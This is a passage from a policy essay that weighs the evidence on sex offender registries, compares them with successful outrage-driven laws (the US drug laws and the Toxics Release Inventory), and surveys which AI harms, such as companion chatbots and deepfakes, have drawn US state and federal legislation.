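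Agan (2011), in *Sex Offender Registries*, found no good evidence that registries had an effect in any of three data sets. The first covered rates of rape and sexual abuse across states and years. The second covered more than 9,600 sex offenders who left prison in 15 states in 1994, and those who had to register were about as likely to reoffend as those who did not. The third covered Washington, D.C., where knowing which areas registered offenders lived in did not help predict where sex crimes happened, after accounting for other influences on crime, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Sex offender registries have virtually no effect on public safety*.

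The best result for notification comes from Minnesota, which used it only for high-risk offenders. Grant Duwe and William Donnay compared these offenders with others released before notification began. Zgoba and Mitchell report that, among the 310 people in this study, the odds of arrest for a new sex offence were about 70 per cent lower with notification, with a margin of error from 32 to 87 per cent. If 10 per cent would have been arrested without notification, that reduction would lower the figure to about 3 per cent.

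Duwe and Donnay found no such difference between the notification group and offenders released in the same period without it. But officials had chosen the notification group because they thought its members were more dangerous, so equal results could mean that notification worked. The comparison with earlier releases is less reliable because reoffending was falling anyway. In Michigan, the share of offenders with a new sex conviction within five years dropped from 4.9 per cent for those released in the late 1990s to 2.9 per cent for those released in the early 2010s. Hanson and colleagues note that rates also fell in Canada, which has never had a public register. That trend is probably too small to explain all of the Minnesota result.

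An early study in Washington State, where notification began, followed 180 high-risk offenders. Notification did not change how many reoffended, but police arrested those under notification sooner when they did. Quicker arrests could spare later victims, which a count of reoffenders would not show. Prescott and Rockoff found no change in the speed or frequency of arrests after reported offences, but their data covered all sex offences, not just those by people under notification.

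Prescott and Rockoff suggested that states should register most offenders with the police but notify the public about only a few. Minnesota's experience fits that advice. The difference between police and public registers may explain some of the disagreement among the studies, but the case for this explanation depends heavily on one indirect analysis.

### Ten years or thirty

The Adam Walsh Act requires long registration periods. Carr (2015), in *The Effect of Sex Offender Registries on Recidivism*, tested whether longer periods reduce recidivism, using the timing of a change in North Carolina law. The state opened its public register on 1 January 1996, and people stayed on it for ten years. In 2006 legislators raised the period to 30 years for everyone still on the register on 1 December. By then about 900 people who had registered in the first eleven months of 1996 had already come off.

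Someone who registered on 30 November 1996 came off the register after ten years, while someone who registered a day later had to stay on it. Nobody in 1996 could have known that the date would matter, so people who registered just before and just after the cutoff should be alike in other ways. Economists call a comparison of these two groups a regression discontinuity.

Carr studied 2,005 offenders who registered within eleven months of the cut-off. About 1.5 per cent of each group had a new sex conviction within three years. Carr's estimates of the effect at the cut-off were all reductions of 0.2 percentage points or less, and none was statistically significant. Breaches of legal supervision, such as parole violations, seemed to fall by between 0.5 and 3 percentage points, perhaps because registrants had more contact with the police.

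The design is convincing, but only about 30 of the 2,005 people (1.5 per cent) reoffended sexually, too few to reveal a moderate effect. Many of those who should have stayed on the register also left it because they died, moved away or won a petition, so Carr thinks the estimates should be roughly doubled. Everyone in the sample had already spent ten years on the register, so the study measures the value of the eleventh to thirteenth years, not the first ten, when the risk is highest.

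### Averaging the studies

Zgoba and Mitchell did a meta-analysis, a weighted average of 42 results from 18 studies of reoffending. The results covered both sex offences and other crimes. On average, the odds of reoffending were 3.8 per cent lower with registration and notification. For sex offences alone, they were 2.2 per cent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Zgoba and Mitchell concluded that the laws had no effect.

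That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The margin of error for the main result runs from a 32 per cent cut in the odds of reoffending to a 35 per cent rise, so the average is consistent with either a useful benefit or a real harm. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. Seven found lower reoffending and five found higher, and all these differences were statistically significant or very nearly so.

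Zgoba and Mitchell did not exclude studies with weak designs, and one doctoral dissertation on 1,985 people in Maryland strongly affects their result. It implies that registration multiplied the odds of reoffending by 25, while no other study in the pool found even a doubling. Because the results varied so widely, the method gave each study almost equal weight, and a simple average of the 18 results on a logarithmic scale reproduces the 3.8 per cent. Without the dissertation, the same average puts the odds of reoffending about 21 per cent lower, which is not quite a statistically significant fall. Without the most favourable study as well, the fall is 13 per cent. The finding of no effect therefore depends heavily on one implausible result, though these figures do not show that the laws work, because other weak studies remain in the pool.

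The total of 474,640 people is also misleading, because 328,260 of it, or 69 per cent, are reported offences in Prescott and Rockoff's data, not people. The average includes their study as a single result, a 50 per cent rise in the odds of reoffending that is not statistically significant. A single number cannot convey their main finding, that police registration and public notification had opposite effects.

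Zgoba and Mitchell left out several important studies, including the New York one, the study of 180 offenders in Washington State and a comparison of rape rates in ten states, mostly because they could not calculate a comparable result. They also left out results that adjusted for differences between offenders, because each study adjusted for different things, though such adjustments often make a comparison fairer. Most of the studies they left out found little or no benefit, so including them would probably not have made the laws look effective.

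The meta-analysis's average also covers only reoffending by adults who had been in prison or jail. If the main benefit of notification is deterring people with no record, the average would not include it.

### Who is on the register

A register can guide police or parents only if the people on it are more dangerous than other people. Hanson and colleagues examined whether this was true of the whole Michigan register, which held 45,145 people in January 2023. About 35,000 were living in the community and most of the rest were in prison. The data came from a lawsuit challenging the register, in which all three researchers were expert witnesses for the plaintiffs.

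About 10 per cent of offenders followed for 20 years had a new sex conviction. The risk was highest just after release. Among offenders released in the late 1990s, 4.9 per cent reoffended in the first five years and 2.2 per cent in the next five.

To estimate how many people now pose very little risk, the researchers began with Static-99R, a standard score that predicts sexual reoffending from factors such as age and criminal record. They had scores for only 4,653 people, so they assumed that the register as a whole had started with the usual mix of scores for convicted sex offenders. They then lowered the risk for each year a person had spent in the community without a new sex offence. Earlier studies, some of them by Hanson, found that the risk roughly halves every five years. A man with an 8 per cent risk at release would have a 4 per cent risk after five years and a 2 per cent risk after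 ten.

Hanson and colleagues set the threshold for very low risk at 2 per cent, roughly the chance that a man in the general population will commit a first sex offence in his lifetime. Risk falls more slowly for people who later commit other crimes, but court records did not reliably show who had done so, so the researchers made two estimates. The share of registered people living in the community who were below the threshold was 47 per cent if all of them had a later conviction for a non-sexual crime, and 57 per cent if none did. By these estimates, about half of the registered people in Michigan's communities are no more likely to commit a sex offence than men in general.

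Michigan's ranking does not help the public find the other half. Like the Adam Walsh Act, the state sorts people into three tiers by crime, with lifetime registration for Tier III, the most serious. But only 28 per cent of the people in Tier III with a Static-99R score were above average risk, compared with 63 per cent in Tier I, the least serious. The ranking seems to be the reverse of actual risk, though the scores came from people who had been in prison in recent years, so the figures may not hold for everyone. Although it is reasonable to base punishment on how serious a crime was, this is a poor way to warn the public about risk.

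Critics argue that undetected offences make low reoffending rates meaningless. Hanson and colleagues reply that they compare registered people with other men, whose offences also go undetected. If detection rates are similar, the comparison holds even though both true rates are higher than the recorded ones. Doubts about whether the findings can be trusted are harder to answer. A court order prevents other researchers from seeing the data, although the computer code is public, and Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that expert witnesses tend to favour the side that hired them. The recorded reoffending rates agree with those in other recent American studies, but the estimate that half are at very low risk depends more on the researchers' model.

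People also make little use of registries. Hanson and colleagues' review of earlier research found that few people check one unless they are moving house or have heard of a local incident, and that those who do usually feel better informed or reassured but take no precautions. Notification was supposed to work by changing what parents and neighbours do, so their inaction may explain its poor results more simply than any effect on offenders does.

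### The burden on the people listed

Many states and towns added residence restrictions, which bar registered people from living near schools, parks and other places where children gather. Zgoba and Mitchell list these restrictions among the policies that grew out of registration, along with satellite tracking, limits on internet use and polygraph tests.

Most offenders know their victims, which limits what a residence restriction can achieve. In Prescott and Rockoff's data, about a quarter of reported sex offences were within families and 31 per cent were by acquaintances. Strangers accounted for 8 per cent, and in another 12 per cent the victim did not know whether they had any connection to the offender. A residence restriction can do little to prevent abuse by a stepfather or a family friend, and it does not stop a registered person from travelling to a school they are barred from living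 near.

Registered people often struggle to find work and housing. In Michigan, 55 per cent had a job, about 3 per cent were homeless when the state supplied the data, and around one in ten had been homeless at some point since registering. These figures do not show how much of this hardship the register causes, because a prison record also makes it harder to find work and more than a quarter of those registered were 60 or older. Partners and children who live with a registered person are also affected, because the state publishes their address.

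Some of this burden eventually falls on new victims if notification raises reoffending, as Prescott and Rockoff suspected, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Carr found no rise in property crime among people whom North Carolina kept on its register, though people who cannot find work might be expected to steal more. But those people had already been on the register for ten years, and the first years after release may be harder.

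People can also remain registered as adults for things they did as children. About 2,900 people on Michigan's list, or 6.4 per cent, were there for something they did before they turned 18. Only eight people on the list in January 2023 were still under 18. Michigan's shortest registration period is 15 years, so a person listed at 15 would normally stay on the list until at least 30.

Running a register also takes up police time. By 2021 American registers held more than 935,000 people. Michigan follows the Adam Walsh Act's schedule, under which people in the top tier report four times a year, those in the middle tier twice and those in the bottom tier once. Of the 35,000 people on its register who live in the community, 70 per cent are in the top tier and 22 per cent in the middle one, so they must make about 116,000 reports a year, not counting reports of changes of job or address. State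 auditors estimated in 2025 that 4,671 of the register's roughly 44,000 entries gave the wrong conviction date, although many may have been wrong by only a day or two.

Hanson and colleagues would rather spend the money on supervising and treating high-risk offenders, and on trained volunteers who help them settle back into ordinary life. Minnesota tested the volunteer scheme in a randomised trial, with encouraging results. In Michigan, much of the reporting now comes from people whose risk has faded. Among registrants who had lived in the community for 20 years or more without a new sex offence, 85 per cent were in the top tier and still had to report four times a year.

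## Laws born of outrage that worked

Some laws passed after public outrage have worked better than Megan's Law, so the poor record of public registries does not prove that outrage makes bad law. These include the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, and a 1986 law that makes factories publicly report the toxic chemicals they release. Scholars widely accept that new regulation follows a crisis or scandal, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law. The alarm behind these three laws was not a moral panic in the strict sense, because each followed a disaster with a large and undisputed number of victims.

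### The elixir and the 1938 Act

In the early 1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against false claims about a medicine, but a company could sell a new one without approval. A bill to strengthen the law reached Congress in 1933. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that its supporters and opponents had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, but the bill had stalled in Congress.

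In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, that it hoped would appeal to children. The company had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and had not tested the mixture, because the law did not require it to. Seventy-one adults and 34 children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. It required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could go ahead. According to the FDA's own history, the public outcry reshaped the drug provisions and pushed the bill through, so outrage seems to have improved this law.

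### Thalidomide and the gap in the Act

Nobody can count the poisonings that the 1938 Act prevented, but thalidomide gives some idea of its value. A German company introduced the drug in 1956 as an unusually safe sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It was soon sold in more than 40 countries. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and many of the affected children were born with hands or feet attached directly to the body.

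In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist it had just hired. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts that she refused to approve the drug because the company had little clinical evidence and no adequate data on long-term toxicity, and that she held out when the company pressured her and her superiors. About a year later, foreign health officials linked thalidomide to birth defects. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States. The drug also directly affected Britain, where the main safety checks came only after a drug was on sale.

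Writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dispute the credit that Kelsey and the FDA receive. They cite drug researchers who think the animal tests of the time would have missed the danger, and they argue that the FDA would eventually have approved the drug. They also report a former colleague's claim that the delay happened because Kelsey had lost some of Merrell's papers. That claim is second-hand and conflicts with the FDA's account. Even if it is true, the delay mattered because the 1938 Act barred Merrell from selling the drug until it had answered her questions. A British company did not need an official's approval.

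The Act had a serious gap, however, because it controlled sales but not trials. Merrell had given thalidomide to nearly 20,000 American patients, including some pregnant women, without the FDA knowing how widely the drug was being used.

Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices since 1959, but his bill had made little progress until thalidomide became a national scandal. The final law dropped his price controls but required companies to show through controlled trials that a new drug was effective, in addition to showing that it was safe. They also had to submit a plan to the FDA before testing a drug on people, get consent from most participants and report harmful side effects. Approval no longer came automatically after 60 days.

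The Cato paper objects that thalidomide was an effective sedative with a safety problem, so a rule about effectiveness would not have helped. That is true of the effectiveness rule, which Kefauver had wanted before the scandal. But the law's rules on trials did address what had happened to Merrell's patients, whom the paper does not mention.

### What proof of effectiveness cost

The 1962 law also required a review of the drugs that the FDA had approved on safety alone since 1938. Thirty panels of six experts examined about 3,400 formulations and found that only 12 per cent were effective for everything their makers claimed. After companies submitted more evidence and fought some findings in court, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work.

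The economist Sam Peltzman thought the law had cost more than the problem it was meant to fix. In 1973 he used drug market trends from before the law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, summarises the result as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16. Peltzman considered whether the missing drugs were ineffective, but ineffective drugs made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. He estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

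Peltzman's sources rated fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs ineffective, far below the FDA's figure of a third. The two figures probably measure different things. Peltzman counted only drugs with a new active ingredient and relied on the opinions of hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association. The FDA counted formulations, many of which must have been new versions of old ingredients, and asked for proof of their makers' claims.

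A more serious objection is that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole difference between his forecast and what happened. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed other possible causes. Companies might already have made the easiest discoveries, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and better science might have led to more safety testing without any law. All of these would also have affected Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry produced for its research spending. The table converts their figures to spending per new drug.

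| Period | United States (millions of 1963 dollars) | Britain (millions of 1963 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

By the late 1960s the cost of developing a new drug had risen about sixfold in the United States and nearly threefold in Britain. After allowing for the British trend, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 law had made each new American drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop. The true effect may be larger, because they treated the entire British rise as unrelated to regulation, although British companies also developed drugs for the American market and Britain had tightened its own safety rules in 1963. British costs rose steeply after 1970, when Britain made proof of effectiveness compulsory, which also suggests that regulation raised costs. But by Grabowski and colleagues'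 estimate the law accounted for only a little over a third of the American increase, which contradicts Peltzman's claim that it explained the whole fall in new drugs.

The Cato analysis also attributes later increases to the law. The cost of developing an approved drug, adjusted for inflation, rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion by the early 2010s. A change made in 1962 is a poor explanation for costs that were still rising fifty years later.

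Part of the burden came from slow reviews. In 1992 Congress reduced it, while still requiring proof, by letting the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to speed up decisions. Mulligan cites research by the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, who found that the change brought large gains to patients and companies with little loss of safety. The 1938 law looks like a clear success. The 1962 law removed many useless medicines and gave doctors far better evidence, but it also kept some useful drugs from patients. Its overall effect remains uncertain because nobody can observe the drugs that companies never developed.

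### Making factories publish their pollution

In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed a law to help American communities prepare for chemical accidents. A few senators added a requirement that manufacturers report their toxic releases every year, which became the Toxics Release Inventory. Graham and Miller (2001) write in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most environmental groups took little interest in the requirement, because publishing figures seemed weak compared with legal limits on pollution.

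The inventory had little to do with Bhopal, since it covers routine releases, most of them lawful, rather than accidents. Manufacturers report how much of each listed chemical their factories release into air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the figures. The law exempts small factories and those that use little of the listed chemicals.

In 1985 Henry Waxman, a California congressman, estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies called the figure paranoid. The first reports gave a total of 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times as much.

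Reported releases fell by 46 per cent between 1988 and 1999, counting only the chemicals and industries that the inventory covered throughout. Most of the fall came in the first five years. Air releases fell by 61 per cent. Total toxic waste, most of which companies recycle or treat, rose by 5 per cent between 1991 and 1999, while manufacturing output rose by 48 per cent.

Investors seem to have put some pressure on companies. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when the figures were first published, in June 1989, journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher releases, and the share prices of reporting companies fell relative to what the wider market would predict. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most that day later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. This does not prove that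 the fall in share prices caused the cuts, because the worst polluters may also have had the most room for cheap improvements.

Graham and Miller describe a simpler motive. Newspapers and campaigners used the data to publish lists of the top polluters, and executives wanted their companies off those lists by the following year. This favoured quick changes, such as new cleaning procedures, over redesigning products. The inventory also counted pounds regardless of how poisonous each chemical was, so a company could improve its total without reducing the worst risks. A company could also switch to a toxic chemical that the inventory did not cover.

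The companies also measured their own success, since the law let them estimate their releases by a method of their choice instead of monitoring them. Graham and Miller cite a study of the years 1991 to 1994 that attributed half of the reported reductions to "paper changes", such as reclassifying a process so that it no longer counted. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported falls did not always match what the monitors recorded. It also tested the reports against Benford's law, a pattern in which many sets of real measurements begin with 1 far more often than with 9. Figures that break the pattern look suspicious. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied the same test to reports on lead and found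 that they had become more accurate over time.

Even if half of the 46 per cent fall was only on paper, releases still fell by about 23 per cent. Some of that fall had other causes, including the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 and the closure of a few large factories. For example, three pulp and paper mills account for 40 per cent of the fall in releases to rivers and other surface water. One closed, another cut production because of weak demand, and the third installed equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. But the inventory's first totals had also strengthened the case for the Clean Air Act Amendments. Mark Cohen, Konar's co-author, concluded in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001) that the inventory led to significant cuts beyond what any law required. He is probably right, though no one has established how large those cuts were.

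The fall has since become less steady. Releases fell by 21 per cent between 2014 and 2023 (EPA, 2025), but rose by about 10 per cent in the last two of those years (Borst, 2025, in *EPA*).

### Four differences from offender registries

The Toxics Release Inventory and the offender registries both publish a list to change behaviour, and the drug laws, like Megan's Law, followed terrible deaths. The table compares these laws on four features that may help explain why their results differ. It covers only a few laws, selected because their results were good or at least well measured. It can't show that these features make a law succeed, since other laws may have had all four and failed.

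| Feature | Drug laws | Toxics Release Inventory | Public offender registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law act on the cause of the harm? | Yes, through tests before sale | Partly, by exposing routine releases | Only for offenders with a conviction |
| Who carries the burden? | Drug companies, and patients who miss out on new drugs | Manufacturers | Registered people, their families and the police |
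| Does the duty yield data on the harm? | Trial results and reports of side effects | Yearly releases by factory and chemical | No, mainly names, addresses and past convictions |
| Can a standing agency revise the rules? | Yes, the FDA within limits set by Congress | Yes, the EPA can change the chemicals and industries covered | Mostly no, because statutes fix the tiers and periods |

The first feature probably matters most. A company that had to show its medicine was safe could not have sold the elixir untested, whereas a register cannot list first-time offenders, who account for most arrests for sex offences.

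The effect of the burden depends partly on whether a person or company can reduce it. A manufacturer could get off the list of top polluters within a year by cutting its releases, but someone in the top tier of Michigan's register stays there for life, however well they behave. Publicity may therefore leave registered people with little to gain from obeying the law, as Prescott and Rockoff suggested, whereas the inventory rewarded polluters for improving. The burden of the drug laws is easy to underestimate, because drug companies can pass costs on and patients who never get a useful drug don't know what they have missed.

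Critics could use the data to check the laws. Marchi and Hamilton could compare companies' reports with readings from the EPA's monitors because the law required the companies to report. Similar reasoning supports requiring AI developers to report incidents. A sex offender register shows where people live but not whether publishing their addresses prevented a crime, so researchers had to work that out from police and court records.

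The EPA could revise the inventory, which let it correct some early mistakes. It added almost 300 chemicals in 1995 and new industries in 1998. The next year, 108 metal mines reported 4 billion pounds of releases, more than the 2.3 billion from about 20,700 factories in the original industries. But an agency can also weaken a law. In December 2006 the Bush administration reduced what some polluters had to report, according to U.S. PIRG (2007), a campaign group.

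The FDA has been able to change its position on individual drugs. Thalidomide is now sold in the United States for some cancers and for skin conditions caused by leprosy, with warnings against its use in pregnancy.

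## Which AI harms get laws

After the elixir deaths, Congress had one obvious harm to prevent. AI presents legislators with dozens, from biased hiring software to models that might one day help someone build a weapon, and they have acted on only a few. State legislatures have passed most of the laws. Congress's main contribution so far is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images.

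### What the states have passed

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tally by the bill-tracking company MultiState. They passed 99 of the 2024 bills and 145 of the 2025 bills. MultiState defines AI bills broadly, including those on study groups and self-driving cars. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), which keeps its own list, counted 159 AI laws in 2025.

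*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new AI laws in 29 states in the first half of 2026, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Legislators were most active on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. They introduced more than 100 bills on these and passed 14, though other counts of chatbot laws differ.

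| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Result | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, NYU | 1 July | 14 laws | Companion-chatbot and similar laws passed in 2026 |
| JCOTS, Virginia | End of July | 16 states | Chatbot laws |
| Gluck and Fryc, Future of Privacy Forum | August | 16 laws in 15 states | Laws that explicitly cover chatbots, passed in 2025 or 2026 |
| Tobey and colleagues | 1 September | 12 states | Companion-chatbot laws, passed in 2025 or 2026 |

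Virginia's figure comes from *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which gives 16 as the number of states in one place and the number of bills in another. The figure probably matches the list in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), which has 16 laws from 15 states because New York passed two. If so, Virginia's "16 states" should be 15. Five of the listed laws date from 2025. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) covers the same states except Maine, New Hampshire and Utah.

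The NYU figure covers only 2026, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Eight of Brennen's 14 laws come from Republican-controlled states, compared with only four of Gluck and Fryc's 2026 laws, so Brennen must include some that they leave out. One may be a Tennessee law that makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support.

The total has grown since the summer. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. On 28 October New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Both states already had a chatbot law, so Gluck and Fryc's list would now have at least 18 laws in 15 states. By November the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot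 Legislation Tracker* (2026) covered about 126 bills in 37 states. The NYU center's yearly total of AI laws, due in December, will be higher than 109.

At most one in seven chatbot bills had become law by July, compared with one in eight of all AI bills in 2025. The subject stands out because so many legislators introduced a bill on it, not because those bills passed unusually often.

### From discrimination to chatbots

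In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Supporters expected other states to follow, but none passed anything as broad in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one before the original took effect. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such protection in 2026. New York's Senate passed a bill on the Colorado model in June, but it still needed the Assembly's approval.

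Most of the laws that states did pass required little of AI companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* breaks down 144 laws from 2025. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video of real people. Another 27 imposed no duties, and 22 covered only public bodies' use of AI. Just 28 put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI.

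Only California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report from the think tank AEI, covers all three states. Connecticut adopted one piece of their approach, protection for whistleblowers. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that legislators in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah also introduced frontier bills.

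### How a harm gets chosen

Chatbot laws began with a victim people could picture. In October 2024 the *New York Times* reported the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. About three months later a California senator introduced the bill that became the state's companion-chatbot law, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counts 13 such lawsuits by March 2026, most of them from parents, and finds that many of the new bills closely follow the complaints in those cases. In *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026), Kira Allmann, the chief policy analyst for Virginia's commission, says the stories had "catapulted the issue into public awareness". That attention does not show how strong the evidence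 of harm is.

Megan's Law also began with a victim's story, and in the experiments by Reed and colleagues, such a story raised support for bills. Algorithmic discrimination rarely produces one, because people rejected for a job by software usually do not know that software rejected them.

A harm is also more likely to get a law when there is someone to blame. A chatbot has one maker, whose name is on the product. In October eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Responsibility for a biased hiring decision is harder to assign because the employer and the software company can each blame the other.

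Unlike the teenagers Cohen described as folk devils, AI companies have lobbyists who can influence the laws against them. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for California's first chatbot law after industry won exemptions for products such as smart speakers and video games. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write rules that exempt some of their main products. Chatbot laws may be popular partly because companies find them acceptable. That would help explain why the laws have so many exemptions, but it doesn't explain well why legislators in 37 states wanted to introduce them.

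Laws on a subject also spread further if both parties support them. Democrats introduced 53 per cent of the chatbot bills the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking in March, and Republicans 46 per cent. In 2025, by Brennen's count, only California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed companion-chatbot laws. In 2026 six Democratic states and eight Republican ones did. The parties mostly worked separately, though. Sponsors from both parties backed 32 per cent of AI laws in 2025 and 31 per cent in 2026. Republican bills were more likely to require strict age checks. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) attributes the shift towards chatbots to their overlap with online child safety, a cause both parties had taken up.

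### Outrage or the federal order

Legislators had another reason to focus on child safety. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered "onerous". But the order also said the federal government should not override some kinds of state law, including child-safety laws and rules on data centres. A legislator who wanted to regulate AI in 2026 could therefore see child safety as the safest subject, even without public outrage.

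Some evidence suggests that this mattered. JCOTS says that several states concentrated on minors because of the exemption. By July, a quarter fewer states had passed AI laws than a year earlier, although the number of laws fell by only a tenth. Allmann said that probably every AI bill in Virginia's 2026 session failed or stalled over fears about the order. The state expects more than $800 million in broadband money, and a legislator quoted in Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) warned against risking it. Another thought colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" for their own caution.

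Virginia is also the best evidence against the exemption being the main cause, because two of the bills that failed there were about chatbots. If the exemption had been decisive, those two should have survived while the others failed. The order's wording may explain why they failed too. Its exemptions apply to the law that the White House was to propose to Congress, but the parts about lawsuits and broadband money list no exemptions.

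The timing also suggests that the order wasn't the cause. California and New York passed their first companion-chatbot laws before Trump signed it, and the retreat from broad discrimination laws had begun by then. Data centres had the same exemption as child safety, yet the number of data-centre laws hardly changed, from 27 by July 2025 to 28 by July 2026, though their content shifted from tax breaks towards restrictions. Brennen's figures show only weak signs that the broadband threat had an effect. States without a new AI law had more money at stake on average ($921 million against $742 million), but the gap roughly halves if California is counted in the other group, where it now belongs.

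Publicised deaths probably put chatbots on the agenda, and the order then reduced the number of states willing to act on AI. The order may have led some of the remaining states to focus their chatbot laws on children, but nobody has measured how many would have done so anyway.

### Two kinds of deepfake

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used AI to make fake nudes from ordinary photos of her and spread them on Snapchat. That month Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her New Jersey high school had done something similar to her. Berry's pictures stayed online for almost nine months, until the office of Ted Cruz, a Texas senator, contacted Snapchat. In June 2024 Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and both girls campaigned for it. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 409 to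 2, close to the 418 to 0 vote for the federal Megan's Law. Trump signed it in May 2025.

The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes this duty from the viewpoint of startups. The duty addresses what went wrong in Berry's case. Her case was not rare. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-safety charity, about one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 20 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

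Election deepfakes also had a famous case. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls. Biden won the primary easily, even though voters had to write in his name. Existing law covered much of the problem. Within three weeks of the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls applied to AI voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million.

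States still passed many new laws. Texas and California had acted in 2019, well before the robocall, and five states had an election-deepfake law by the end of 2023. A year later about 20 did, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. The robocall doesn't explain all of the increase, since 2024 was a presidential election year and legislators would have worried about fakes anyway.

Fears about election deepfakes mostly did not come true in 2024. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, found that half of the cases it studied from around the world were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The News Literacy Project, an education charity, found generative AI in only about 6 per cent of roughly 1,000 false claims about the American election. The new laws are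 probably not the reason the fears did not come true, because most states had none. Neither study measured whether any particular fake changed votes.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) puts this spending in the 2026 midterms at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them had no AI label. Some were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Texas Senate candidate, while others used AI in place of stock footage. Many state laws cover only deceptive depictions of candidates close to an election, so an unlabelled video did not necessarily break the law. These early figures do not measure any effect on votes.

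Legislatures passed laws on sexual and election deepfakes at about the same time. Sexual deepfakes already had many real victims, while legislators had only one prominent fake call and a reasonable fear of harm to justify the election laws.

### Frontier laws without a victim

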